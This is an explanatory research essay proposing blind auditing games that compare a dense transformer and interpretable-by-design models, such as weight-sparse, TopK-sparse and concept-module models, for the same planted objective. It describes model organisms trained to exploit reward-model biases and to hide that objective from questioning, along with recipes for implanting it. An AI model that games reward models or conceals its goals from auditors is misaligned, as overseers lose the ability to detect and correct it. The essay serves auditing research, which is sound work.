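# Comparing a dense transformer and an interpretable-by-design model by auditing both for the same planted objective

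## The question and the experiment that would answer it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal workings. Most of it concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots, and most language models are dense transformers. A transformer is a network with the standard layered design, and "dense" means that nearly all of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are nonzero and that training did not push any part of it to be readable. People who want to understand such a model have to study it afterwards with separate tools. The sparse autoencoder is among the best known of these. A smaller line of research builds models whose internal parts people can read directly, but these models are usually less capable or less efficient.

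Whether interpretability tools can make up for a dense transformer's opaque design is an open question. One way to test this is to train the same secret goal into a dense transformer and an interpretable-by-design model, give both to investigators who know neither the goal nor which model is which, and count how often they find the goal in each.

### Reading a finished model and building a readable one

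A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, passes them through its layers and turns the result back into text. The numbers in between are called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to brain activity, which is also hard to decode.

A neuron is a single entry in one of those lists. Neurons are poor units to study because, as *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) explains, those in language models are usually found to be polysemantic, meaning that each one responds to many unrelated inputs. Researchers would rather study features, which are properties of the input that the model represents and a person can name, such as past tense or the name of a character. One hypothesis about why neurons don't match features is called superposition. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues,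 2025) describes it as the idea that a dense model approximates the computations of a much larger, untangled sparse network.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the tangle. It is a separate network, and researchers train it on the activations of a finished model. Given an activation vector x, it computes a score for every entry in a large dictionary, keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero. It then adds up the K surviving dictionary vectors, each weighted by its score, to get an approximation x̂ of the original. In the common "TopK" version this is

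x̂ = W_dec · TopK(W_enc · x + b_enc) + b_dec

where the columns of W_dec are the dictionary vectors and the b terms are learned offsets. The dictionary is much longer than x, and only K entries can be active at once, so training pushes each entry towards standing for one thing. A person or another language model then looks at the texts that activate an entry most strongly and writes a label for it.

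The alternative is a model that needs no such add-on. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test to distinguish the two approaches. A method is intrinsic if the readable parts are part of the model's computation, so that changing one of them directly changes the output. An SAE fails this test because the model computes its answers without it and x̂ only approximates x. An interpretable-by-design model passes because the auditor reads the same parts the model uses. Some designs achieve this by forcing most weights to zero, others by letting only a few neurons fire at a time.

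The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct could be the part that matters. Gao and colleagues, who built the weight-sparse models, add that an explanation based on a learned dictionary may partly reflect the dictionary rather than the model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) argues that a large fraction of individual weights in such models can be explained on their own, which is not true of dense models. But Gao and colleagues concede that weight-sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the capabilities of the leading systems, whereas researchers can attach an SAE to a model that people already use. If a dense model with an SAE is nearly as easy to understand, there is little reason to train a weight-sparse model instead.

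### Why the existing scores do not settle it

There are already numbers that favour the readable models, and they are large.

Korznikov and colleagues measured how well a written description predicts when a neuron activates. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, a language model described the neuron from the passages that activate it most, then used only that description to sort 20 new passages into ten that activate the neuron and ten that do not. Guessing would score 0.5. The neurons of their sparse model scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same language-modelling loss and 0.667 for a dense model of the same width. This is good evidence that the sparse neurons are more readable than dense neurons. But nobody in the dispute proposes to read a dense model neuron by neuron. SAEs were developed because that works badly, so the comparison that matters is between sparse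 neurons and SAE features.

Gao and colleagues instead measured the size of circuits, the sets of connected parts that each carry out one behaviour. They took 20 small Python tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string, and for each one deleted as much of the model as they could while keeping its error on the task below a target. The circuits left in the weight-sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those left in a dense model with comparable pretraining loss. Here too, they analysed the dense model using its own neurons and channels, without an SAE. They call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and a researcher spent about a day on each of three circuits checking that a person could follow it. Auditing poses a further problem, because the pruning needs a task to start from and an auditor looking for a hidden goal does not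 know what the task is.

Korznikov and colleagues know exactly which neurons are active in their sparse model, so they could train an SAE on one layer's output and check whether it recovered the vectors those neurons write. They gave the SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active entries, which nobody knows for an ordinary model. The true vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.465 with their closest matches in the SAE's dictionary, where 1 would be a perfect match. This looks bad for SAEs, but the model has only five layers and was trained on children's stories. An auditor also may not need accurate vectors, since an approximate feature that points towards the right topic could be enough.

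People want interpretability so that they can learn things about a model that they did not already know. All of these scores measure an earlier step, and we cannot safely assume that good scores lead to new discoveries. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that some tools surfaced good evidence when tested alone but did not help an AI investigator that had access to them.

### Planting something and looking for it

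The more direct test needs a model with a concealed behaviour that the researchers already know about. Researchers make one by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) defines the result, a model organism, as a model intentionally trained to show a particular behaviour, as a simplified stand-in for the undesired behaviours that arise on their own. The planted behaviour is called a hidden objective when it is a goal that shapes what the model does and that the model does not disclose when questioned.

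In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. Black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. With them, auditors can ask questions, continue a conversation, or force the model to begin its reply with chosen words. White-box tools, such as SAEs, also use the model's weights or activations. The standard measure of a tool's value is its uplift, the gain in audit success over the same audit without it.

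The game is useful because its right answer is known. In an ordinary audit, nobody can say what the auditors missed, which is why Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* proposes such games. But a planted objective is still a stand-in for problems that arise unplanned, and some evidence suggests that this matters. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviours that nobody had planted in the models. They asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour, with and without access to white-box tools. Three tools that had helped in earlier auditing games, including SAEs, did not improve the agent's predictions. Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering a goal, so this result does not overturn the earlier findings, but it does mean that success on a planted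 objective may not carry over to unplanned problems.

### The 2025 auditing game

The whole design is based on an auditing game that researchers at Anthropic ran in 2025. The game's target, the model being audited, exploited flaws in reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. Every reward model has biases and may give high scores to answers that people do not want. The planted objective was to seek those high scores. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the documents used to teach the target 52 such biases. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it does not suit the dish, and lower scores to health advice that sends the user to a doctor. The documents also state that reward models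 give extremely low scores to any answer acknowledging that flaws in training might affect the model's behaviour, so the objective itself gives the target a reason to conceal it. The red team also trained the target specifically not to reveal the objective.

The replication gives a reason to call this an objective rather than a list of odd habits. The researchers kept five biases out of the later training, which taught the model to act on the others, and the finished model exploited those five as well.

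Four teams of human auditors then investigated the original model without knowing what it was hiding, and three found it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without that access failed. This limits how much the result supports white-box tools, and SAEs were only one of several techniques used. Because only one team lacked the data, we also cannot separate the effect of the missing data from that team's skill. The game showed that blinded auditors can find a concealed objective in a dense model, but it was not designed to measure how much any one tool, or the model's architecture, contributed.

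Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents. A single agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved it 13% of the time, and running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search over the training data were both key to solving the puzzle.

The replication on a different dense model (Llama 3.3 70B) shows that a readable trace of the planted objective does not guarantee a successful audit. After concealment training, the simple black-box methods that Sheshadri and colleagues tried revealed almost nothing. An SAE trained on the original Llama had a feature that became active where the model was exploiting a bias: at a needless decimal point, an unprompted film recommendation, and an encouragement to vote. But in ordinary text the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific content, including chemistry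 terms, so an auditor who saw it labeled from such text might well have overlooked it. The researchers ran no auditing game on the replica, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

When asked to continue a text that describes "the assistant" in the third person, the original game's model gave information about the biases in 11.4% of samples, while the replica's rate was close to zero. If auditors can get the answer through such black-box methods, they will find it in both architectures without using the readable parts. The resulting tie would provide no evidence about the models' internals.

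### The version with two architectures

The cross-architecture experiment keeps the structure of the 2025 game but makes three changes. First, there are two targets, a dense transformer and an interpretable-by-design model. Second, both carry the same hidden objective, and the builders check before the audit that it is about equally strong in each. Third, the auditors know neither the objective nor which kind of model they have. The model type is hidden because an auditor who believes that interpretable models are easier to audit may search one for longer, or give up sooner on a dense model after an hour of confusing output, and the result would then partly measure that belief. Hiding the model type is also the hardest part to arrange, since a white-box tool tends to reveal it.

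Nobody seems to have published an experiment with this design, but this is based on only one search of arXiv, the preprint server, which found none among papers since June 2025. The search did not cover the wider web or the blogs where AI companies often publish such work, so one could exist.

Parts of this experiment have already been done. Szablewski and colleagues trained the same three quirks into two small models from different families. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes planting three objectives, including the promotion of an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, in a Mistral model and a Qwen model. It reports SAE features whose most strongly activating passages name the planted objective outright. Both studies used only ordinary models, not ones designed to be interpretable. The dessert result also came from ranking features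 by how differently they respond to prompts that bring out the objective and prompts that do not, and a blind auditor would not have prompts sorted that way. Korznikov and colleagues compare a sparse model with matched dense ones on label scores.

### Two questions that the experiment could answer

"Which model is easier to audit?" can mean two things, and they call for different experiments.

The experiment could answer either of two questions. The first is whether building a model to be readable makes a planted objective easier to find, with everything else equal. To answer it, the organisers have to keep the tools, model size, training data and general ability as similar as they can across the two models. The second is whether a readable model is easier to audit than a dense one when each is audited with the best tools that exist for it today. In that case, differences in how mature the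 tools are count as part of the result.

The two questions could easily have opposite answers. Dense transformers have had years of work on SAEs, labelled dictionaries and software for browsing them, while most interpretable-by-design models have had little of the kind. A dense model and its tools might therefore be the easier package to audit today, even if its architecture is harder to audit. Someone choosing a model to deploy next year needs to compare packages, while someone deciding whether to fund a larger readable model needs to compare architectures, because tools can catch up later. An experiment that doesn't settle on one question before the results are in will probably answer neither, since almost every later decision, starting with which two models to use, depends on that choice.

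Four things can spoil the comparison under either reading.

- Unequal implantation: the objective may sit in one model more strongly, or in a form that is easier to read, for reasons that have nothing to do with architecture.
- Unequal tools: one model may come with better-developed instruments, which is fatal to a claim about architecture and has to be stated openly in a claim about packages.
- Unequal auditors: people differ in skill, and nobody can audit a second model for the same objective with fresh eyes once they know the answer.
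- Too few trials: if four teams audit each model and three succeed on one but only one on the other, simple counting shows that a split at least that uneven would turn up almost half the time between two equally easy models (34 of the 70 ways to distribute four successes among eight teams).

Unequal implantation is the least visible of these, because checking that the models show the quirk equally often does not catch it. Szablewski and colleagues tuned the training of their models until nearly all the variants of a given quirk showed it about equally often, mostly within six percentage points of a common reference. White-box tools still revealed the quirk far more readily in some variants than in others. *How to train your model organism* (2026) likewise found that measures of how realistic a model organism is correlate with how well audits of it go, though it does not claim that one causes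 the other. Both results come from comparisons among ordinary models. There is no reason to expect the problem to be smaller between a dense transformer and a model with a different internal design, where the same training recipe may not even run unchanged.

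## Choosing the two models

The target of the 2025 game was a chat assistant that could talk about many subjects and pursue one objective across all of them without revealing it. Most interpretable-by-design models can do none of this. They are small, trained on one narrow kind of text, and built to show that a person can read them. The models with the cleanest dense counterparts are therefore the least able to conceal an objective, so the choice of pair determines much of what the audit can show.

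Three designs are worth considering. One limits the connections between neurons, one limits how many neurons can fire at once, and one adds a layer of labelled concepts just before the output.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues train models based on the design of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. After every training step they keep the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, so that every matrix has the same fraction of nonzero weights. This fraction starts at 100% and shrinks over roughly the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at many points inside each layer.

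In a dense transformer, a neuron reads from every channel of the hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The model can therefore freely spread one concept over hundreds of channels. When each neuron has only a handful of connections, spreading a concept uses up scarce connections, so training tends to give the concept its own neuron or channel. A person can then trace the connections. For example, in a circuit that closes Python strings with the right quotation mark, one neuron detects the opening mark and another records whether it was single or double. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text, then copies the type to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

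The dense counterpart is a model with about the same pretraining loss, which is the average penalty for predicting text badly, so the two models are about equally good at predicting text. The 16-fold difference in circuit size comes from this comparison. Circuit size is less relevant to an auditor than the number of other connections attached to the circuit, because the auditor doesn't know the task and has to sort through all of them. Gao and colleagues found that the main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, of which the circuit uses 9, and they are optimistic that someone could work it out without data from the task. But they think the circuit that counts nested brackets would be difficult to trace without such data. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and some further components that the team left out of its description add another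 1,217.

There is good evidence that people can explain these circuits. But the only support for the idea that they could find one unprompted is an untested expectation about the easiest case, counting brackets, which is trivial compared with seeking high scores from reward models.

These models have severe limits as hosts for a hidden objective. All of them were trained on Python code, and most read only 256 tokens (word fragments) at a time. They can continue a program but cannot answer a question, so the objective would have to be a coding habit, such as preferring one library over another. They are also hard to scale up. Gao and colleagues say that keeping a model readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge, and that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. They would like to build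 a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. A weight-sparse model of that size would be a far better host. Gao and colleagues call the proposed series "model organisms", by which they mean specimens for studying circuits, with nothing planted in them.

The same team also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, using learned maps called bridges to translate activations between the two at each layer. When they edited the sparse model's quotation-type channel and sent the edit across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. This pair is unsuitable for comparing audits because the sparse model learned to imitate the dense one, so an objective that auditors found in it would also be evidence about the dense model. Gao and colleagues note that each bridge can be viewed as an SAE whose dictionary is the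 sparse model's activations. A bridged model is therefore better treated as an auditing tool than as a model to audit.

### The TopK Sparse Transformer

Korznikov and colleagues leave the weights alone and limit how many neurons can fire. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part and a part called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which contains the neurons. In their model the MLP computes

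MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

Here x is the vector that enters the MLP. Multiplying it by V_in gives one score per neuron, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. The MLP then applies the same TopK step as an SAE, with the columns of V_out in place of the dictionary vectors. Because this step is part of the model itself, there is no reconstruction error. In the main model each layer has 8,192 neurons and only 8 of them fire at any position, which pushes each one to specialise. One neuron fires at the moral of a story ("learned a lesson"), another at loud noises. The attention part is still ordinary, so an auditor who reads the neurons sees only part of the model's computation.

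The main advantage of this candidate is that it comes with more closely matched pairs of sparse and dense models than any other. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models, one for every combination of seven widths (1 to 64 times the hidden state size of 256) and five sparsity settings (K of 8, 16, 32 or 64, or no limit). All 35 started from the same random seed and trained on the same data in the same order. The seven with no limit on K are ordinary dense transformers, so dense counterparts already exist at several sizes. All the models are public.

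Besides the neuron-label score of 0.866, there is a little more evidence that the sparse model is readable. For 16 story openings, the team searched for the smallest group of neurons that could reproduce at least 95% of the probability the model gave to its next word. In 15 cases they found a group of 50 or fewer neurons, with a median size of 12. They don't report running this search on the dense models, so we can't tell how much of the result is due to sparsity.

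But it is a toy model, and its team says that a model of this size, trained on children's stories, can't represent abstract reasoning, world knowledge or long-range connections. Someone could train it to resolve every quarrel with the arrival of a friendly fox, but that would be a habit rather than an objective, and a model that only continues stories can't produce a denial that it has one.

Could the design grow? Across the grid, validation loss (the loss on text held back from training) is close to

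loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the width multiplier. Both exponents are small, but the one on width is larger, so extra width can compensate for extra sparsity. Tightening K from 64 to 8 takes only about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss the same. Korznikov and colleagues see a path here towards larger readable models. The formula fits their grid well, but a chat assistant is a very long way outside it.

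### Models with a concept module

Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs, is the only candidate that can already follow instructions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it. All the results below are the developer's own.

Most of Steerling is an ordinary stack of transformer layers, which turns the input into a hidden state h. Normally h goes straight to an output matrix W, which gives every token y in the vocabulary a score called a logit. Guide Labs inserts a concept module between the two, which rewrites h as a sum of three parts:

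h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first term, k̂, covers the known concepts. To get these, the team had a language model tag 44 million short passages, merged the tags into more than 33,000 named concepts, and trained an annotator to label the whole training corpus with them. Inside Steerling, a small network predicts how strongly each concept is present. Each concept has its own vector, and k̂ is the sum of those vectors weighted by the predictions. The unknown channel, û, works the same way with about three times as many concepts, which the model learns during training and nobody has named. The residual, ε, is what remains of h after subtracting k̂ and û.

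Because the output step is linear, the logit of any token splits in the same way:

ℓ_y = k̂ᵀW_y + ûᵀW_y + εᵀW_y

The known term is the sum of one contribution per named concept. An auditor can therefore rank the concepts by how much each contributed to a word the model produced. These contributions and the other two terms add up exactly to the word's logit. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at any position.

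The parts would add up exactly to h for any set of concepts, including random ones, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts miss. Anyone could split a dense model's final hidden state in the same way, using an SAE and its reconstruction error. The split's usefulness therefore depends on how much of the prediction passes through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues write that the split would be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous" if most of the prediction came from the residual. To discourage this, they randomly drop the residual during training and train the unknown concepts to absorb what the known ones miss. On their measure, the concepts account for 0.893 of the total size of the contributions in the instruction-tuned model. But this figure combines known and unknown concepts, and an auditor would have to work out what an unknown concept means from examples, just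 as with an SAE feature.

Another limit is that the module sits at the end of the model. The layers below it are an ordinary opaque network, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that the whole model is understandable. They also fixed the list of concepts before training, and most of the concepts describe what a passage is about. An objective such as pleasing reward models would probably influence the computation in the lower layers and reach the module as "chocolate" or "film recommendations". The auditor would then see correctly labeled symptoms of the objective, but not the objective itself.

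Guide Labs also trained four families of smaller models, which supply the matched pairs. Two families are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token at a time from left to right, as most chat models do. The other two are diffusion models, which learn to fill in blanked-out tokens and write by filling in a block of blanks. Steerling is a diffusion model that works in blocks of 64 tokens. Each type has one family with the concept module and one without, trained on the same data with the same schedule. The autoregressive pair is particularly useful because most auditing tools assume an autoregressive model.

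The developer's main claim is that the module shifts the scaling of these models by "a small, fixed offset" and that the penalty does not grow with size. The evidence for this is weaker than the wording suggests. The module makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million weights but only 4% of Steerling, so it handicaps the smallest concept models most. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is. Their fitted curves imply that, with unlimited resources, the autoregressive model would have a lower loss with the module than without it (1.19 against 1.86), but this is more likely a side effect of the handicap than a real benefit.

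Published results compare Steerling itself with other developers' models, which used 2 to 16 times as much training computation. Before instruction tuning, Steerling averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, which its developer says is within about 10% of the others. After instruction tuning, it averages 33.6% on a different set of six. Five of the other models appear in both comparisons, and Steerling scores 10% below their simple average before instruction tuning and 26% below it afterwards. The change in benchmarks may explain part of this drop, but the instruction-tuned version, which an auditor would talk to, is clearly weaker than current chat models of its size.

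Guide Labs made that version by supervised fine-tuning of Steerling on example conversations. It had no reinforcement learning, the stage that uses reward models, so an objective about pleasing reward models would refer to training it never had. The measure of overlap between known and unknown concepts, where lower is better, rose from 1.546 to 2.863 after fine-tuning, even though the team kept its interpretability losses on throughout. (Guide Labs describes this change as a decrease, but also mentions more overlap, which fits the higher number.) The other measures held steady or improved slightly. Planting an objective means more fine-tuning, so builders should repeat these measurements afterwards.

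### The objection to training on labels

Critics can object that a concept-module model may look readable without being so. Guide Labs trained Steerling to activate the labels an annotator would choose. If the right labels become active, this shows that the training worked, but not that the labels describe what the model is computing.

Researchers call one form of the problem concept leakage. Training a model to predict text pushes useful information into any available channel, including those that already have a label. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The concept's calculated contribution is correct, but its label is incomplete. An incomplete label could be worse for an auditor than no label. If a planted objective works partly through a concept labelled "cooking", the auditor could dismiss the concept because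 its name seems innocent, whereas they would have to investigate an unlabelled feature.

A test by Guide Labs, the model's developer, shows that a concept's label can fail to describe the mechanism behind it. Late in pretraining, the team added a concept's vector to the hidden state and checked whether the module detected that concept. For roughly a third of the concepts it never did, however strongly the vector was added. The team then trained the model to respond to these additions, and its scores on a steering benchmark improved. Because the model is now trained for steering, successful steering is weaker evidence that the concepts were meaningful to begin with.

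Madsen and colleagues have two partial answers. During pretraining, they often replaced the model's predicted concepts with the annotated ones, which stops the output layer from relying on extra information hidden in the predictions. They also checked whether the words that a concept's vector makes more likely match the concept's label, which no part of pretraining had directly rewarded. An AI judge rated the match 3.73 out of 5 on average. Both safeguards weaken after pretraining. The replacements fell to zero during the next stage of training. That stage also rewarded the model for producing a concept's characteristic words when the concept was injected, so the slightly higher scores afterward are less independent evidence.

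A better reply is that a blind audit does not have to trust the labels. Nobody annotated the training data for the planted objective, so label training cannot produce a success by itself. If the labels are only cosmetic, auditors will waste time on labels unrelated to the objective and do no better than on a dense twin. The objection is therefore a reason to test such a model rather than leave it out. The test works only if the objective has no entry of its own in the concept library. With more than 33,000 concepts, an objective like promoting a particular cuisine could easily match one, and the concept model would win because of that match, which has little to do with finding unknown objectives. The builders should search the library before they choose the objective.

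The weight-sparse and TopK models avoid this problem because training did not assign meanings to their neurons. The drawback is that an auditor starts without any names for the neurons.

### What to hold equal

Whichever interpretable design the organisers choose, they need a dense model to compare it with. Two models with different architectures cannot be equal in everything, so the organisers have to choose which properties to match. The main options are loss, number of parameters (weights), training computation and training data.

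Korznikov and colleagues scored two different dense counterparts to the Sparse Transformer, and their results show how much depends on the choice of counterpart. The sparse model scored 0.866 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.91).

| Dense counterpart | Neurons per layer | Label score (95% interval) | Sparse model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 (0.55–0.65) | 0.261 |
| Same width, and so the same number of parameters | 8,192 | 0.667 (0.61–0.72) | 0.199 |

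Matching the dense model on width instead of loss reduces the sparse model's lead by about a quarter. The sparse model's score above chance (0.5) is 3.5 times that of the dense model with the same loss, but only 2.2 times that of the one with the same width. This is roughly what superposition would predict, since a wider dense model has more neurons and less need to represent several features with each one. The intervals for the two dense models overlap, so the size of the change is uncertain, but the sparse model is well ahead of both. In an audit with a handful of teams, the effect might be much smaller, and the choice of dense model could then determine whether it is detected.

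Matching on loss makes sense for a question about architecture. A more capable model may be able to carry a subtler objective and hide it better, making it harder to audit for reasons unrelated to readability. In the Sparse Transformer grid, loss at a given width falls as more neurons are allowed to fire, so the dense model of equal width is more capable. The drawback of matching on loss is that the readable model has to be larger or use more compute. Two models can also reach the same average loss with different strengths, so the organisers should check a few relevant skills. Loss cannot be used to match a diffusion model with an autoregressive one, because Guide Labs measures the two in different ways.

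A parameter count is less objective than it sounds, because it depends on which parameters are counted. If 1 in 1,000 of a weight-sparse model's weights is nonzero, counting all the weights gives a total 1,000 times as large as counting only the nonzero ones. In a small concept-module model, most of the parameters are in the module, so the count depends heavily on whether the module is included.

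Matching the two models on training computation suits a buyer with a fixed budget. It would leave a weight-sparse model far less capable than the dense one, because a weight-sparse model needs at least 100 times as much computation to reach the same ability. A large concept-module model would barely be affected. The Guide Labs families come close to equal computation, but the team gave the models with the module slightly more, so the organisers would have to pick pairs from the sweep carefully.

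Any test of architecture should use the same training data for both models, as the Sparse Transformer grid and the Guide Labs families do internally. Otherwise one model may have learned more about the subject of the objective. The amount of data also matters. Gao and colleagues found that training their sparse models on more tokens lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Madsen and colleagues found that more tokens mainly improved how well concepts matched their labels, while more parameters mainly improved the separation of known from unknown concepts. Changing the basis for matching the two models can therefore change how readable the interpretable model is, as well as which dense model it is compared with.

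For the architecture question, the best plan is to train both models on the same data, match them on loss, and add a second dense model with the same number of parameters as the readable one if there are enough auditors. If the readable model is easier to audit than both dense models, the conclusion does not depend on which one it is compared with. If it is easier to audit than only one of them, the organisers should report that as the result. For the package question, it is better to match the models on what a buyer would care about, such as performance on a particular job or the cost of running the model, and let everything else differ.

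It may eventually be possible to make the dense model by training it to copy the sparse one. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to reproduce the outputs of one layer of their sparse model, using an eighth as many neurons, and got a normalised error of 0.078. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. If someone could do this for a whole model after planting the objective, the two targets would behave almost identically and differ mainly in how readable they are. So far this has been done for one layer of a toy model, and small errors could add up over many layers.

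### The candidate pairs

No existing pair meets all the experiment's requirements. The models in the Sparse Transformer grid are very well matched, but they can't conceal an objective. Steerling can converse, but it has no matching model without the module. Unless Guide Labs already has one with 8 billion weights, someone would have to train it, and Steerling's pretraining alone took about 161,000 GPU-hours (320 GPUs running for three weeks). A pair of models with about a billion weights each, the size at which Guide Labs tested its design choices, would take much less compute to train. The pair would still need instruction tuning, and it is unknown whether a concept model that small can conceal an objective.

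Comparing Steerling with an existing dense chat model would be cheaper. The most similar is LLaDA 8B, a diffusion model of the same size without a concept module. But its instruction-tuned version averages 54.7% on the benchmarks where Steerling averages 33.6%, so it would be hard to tell whether a difference in audit results came from ability or design. An autoregressive model such as Llama 3 8B would add another difference, because auditors can set the end of a diffusion model's reply and let it fill in the middle, which they cannot do with a model that writes from left to right.

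A sensible order would be to rehearse the procedure on the Sparse Transformer, where a failed attempt wastes little work, and then put most of the effort into two models, one with the concept module and one without.

| Pair | Can hold a conversation | Can carry a general objective | Can conceal it | What a result would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer and a dense model of equal loss | No, they continue Python code | No, only a coding habit | No, they cannot answer questions | Whether sparse wiring helps auditors find a narrow habit |
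| TopK Sparse Transformer and a dense model from the same grid | No, they continue children's stories | No, only a storytelling habit | No, they cannot answer questions | Whether specialised neurons help in a toy model, with almost everything else equal |
| Small autoregressive models with and without the concept module | Only after instruction tuning, and probably poorly | Perhaps a simple one | Untested | Whether the module helps in the kind of model that most auditing tools assume |
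| Steerling-8B and a new twin without the module | Yes | Probably | Untested | Whether the module helps in a working chat model |
| Steerling-8B and an existing dense chat model with its own tools | Yes | Probably | Shown in a larger dense model, untested in Steerling | Which package is easier to audit today, but not whether architecture is the reason |

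## Implanting the same objective in both models

Researchers developed their methods for planting objectives by working on dense transformers. These methods can ruin an interpretable-by-design model, or leave it with something that resembles the dense model's objective only on the prompts the builders tested. The builders therefore need to decide what "the same objective" means before they train either model.

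### Four meanings of "the same objective"

Two models could share an objective in any of four senses:

- The same training data: both models learned from the same texts, in the same amount.
- The same behaviour: both show the planted behaviour equally often on prompts meant to trigger it. The share of responses that show it is the expression rate.
- The same generalisation: both extend the behaviour equally far to cases that the training left out.
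- The same mechanism: both produce the behaviour through the same internal steps.

Training two models on the same documents does not guarantee that they learn the same objective. Sheshadri and colleagues, who replicated the 2025 auditing game's target on Llama, showed their model news articles, one of which revealed a new preference of reward models, such as a preference for bullet points. They then asked about an unrelated article and checked whether the answer followed the preference more often when the news attributed it to reward models than when the news attributed it to someone else, such as a mathematician. This difference grew by 11 percentage points over training in the earlier model organism, built on Anthropic's Haiku, but only slightly in Llama, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. Both models had learned about reward models from the same documents, but their later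 training differed, so the choice of base model may not be the cause.

The two models should show the planted behaviour equally often and generalise it equally well. If one model shows the behaviour twice as often, an auditor who only chats with it gets twice as many chances to notice, whatever its internals look like. Generalisation matters because it distinguishes an objective from a list of habits. Suppose the dense model has learned the objective of getting high scores from reward models, while the readable model has only memorised a few dozen odd habits. An auditor looking for a goal could find one only in the dense model, because the readable model would not have one.

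Both models should learn from the same texts, but the builders need to be able to vary how much they train each one. Szablewski and colleagues had to adjust the learning rate and the amount of data even to match dense models with one another, and matching two different architectures will probably require larger adjustments.

Matching how far the two models generalise could hide a real difference between the architectures, because a readable architecture may naturally learn narrower goals. The builders can record this difference by measuring how far each model generalises after the same amount of training, before they adjust anything. The result would be evidence about how objectives form, which is separate from the audit's purpose of measuring how easily people find them.

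Requiring both models to use the same mechanism would remove the effect the experiment is meant to measure. The case for a readable architecture is that it stores an objective in a different form, one that a person can follow. It also isn't clear how the builders could make the mechanisms match, since one model might use a single neuron where the other uses a pattern spread over hundreds.

Readability depends on the training recipe as well as the architecture, as Szablewski and colleagues' variants showed. If the builders plant the objective with different recipes in the dense and readable models, nobody can tell whether the recipe or the architecture caused a difference in readability. So they should use the same recipe wherever it can run on both models.

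### The recipe on a dense model

The replication is the best-documented recipe for an objective of this kind. It starts from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished chat model, and has three stages. In every stage Sheshadri and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that leaves the original weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + B·A

The adapter's rank, which is the number of columns in B, was 256. The team trained a new adapter at each stage while keeping the earlier ones fixed, and added them together after the last stage.

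The first stage used the same text prediction as pretraining to teach the model facts from the synthetic documents, which describe 52 biases of reward models. No example at this stage showed an assistant acting on the biases.

The second stage taught the model to exploit the biases. The team used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. They sampled six answers to each prompt, four of them with instructions to aim for a high reward, and a classifier counted the biases each answer exploited. The two answers with the highest counts were used as the better answers in the pairs, and the two with the lowest counts as the worse ones.

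To hold five biases out of this stage, the team discarded every example where one of them was relevant, which left 46 biases for training. (Their post counts 52 biases in the documents but 51 at this stage.) They then wrote 100 prompts for each of ten biases, five trained and five held out, and an AI judge checked whether the answers exploited them. DPO raised the rate of exploitation for both the trained and the held-out biases. The model had never seen an example of an assistant acting on the held-out biases, so it must have combined what it had read about them with a more general tendency to do what reward models favour.

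When the team instead used plain supervised fine-tuning, training the same model only to imitate the high-reward answers, it exploited the trained biases more often but the held-out ones *less* often than it had after reading the documents alone. The team suggests that this happened because its filter may have missed examples where a held-out bias was relevant but the answer didn't exploit it. A model that imitates those answers learns not to exploit the bias. DPO trains only on the difference between two answers, so the model learns nothing about a held-out bias from a pair in which neither answer exploits it. The team did not test this explanation. Whether or not it is right, a builder who measured only trained biases would have seen an increase under both methods and might have concluded that the two methods had planted the same objective.

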